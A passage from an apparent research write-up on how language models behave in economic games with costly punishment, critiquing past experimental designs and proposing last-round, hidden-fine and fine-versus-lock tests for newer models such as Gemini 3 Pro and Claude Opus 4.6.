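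The original prompts also never mentioned later rounds. A model that assumed it would choose only once would have had no future score to protect in either version, so Gemini's steady choices are weak evidence too. The experiment concerns harm to the model, not to others, but a last-round test of fines could go wrong in the same way. The tester should state in the ordinary version that the game will continue, and collect the same number of answers in each version.

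### What the newest models have not been through

The models that could pay to punish in these experiments, including Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are older and much less capable than recent ones. Affonso's study includes newer models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one of its 38 games lets an observer pay to fine someone who has divided money selfishly. However, for this group of games, Affonso describes measuring the size of offers and how often models reject them, not how often observers pay for a fine. Other researchers could look for those fines in the public data, although the strongest models played only one trial against each strategy.

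No published experiment seems to have given the strongest current models the more revealing tests of motive, such as whether they fine others in the last round, whether they impose hidden fines, and whether they choose a fine over a cheaper lock.

Affonso's results suggest that the best test may depend on the model. Gemini 3 Pro completely stopped cooperating in round 10, so it apparently took the end of the game into account. A last-round fine from Gemini would therefore be fairly strong evidence of a purpose beyond securing future cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved much the same in round 10 as in round 9, so a last-round fine from Claude could just reflect its usual play. For Claude, the choice between a fine and a lock would be more informative.
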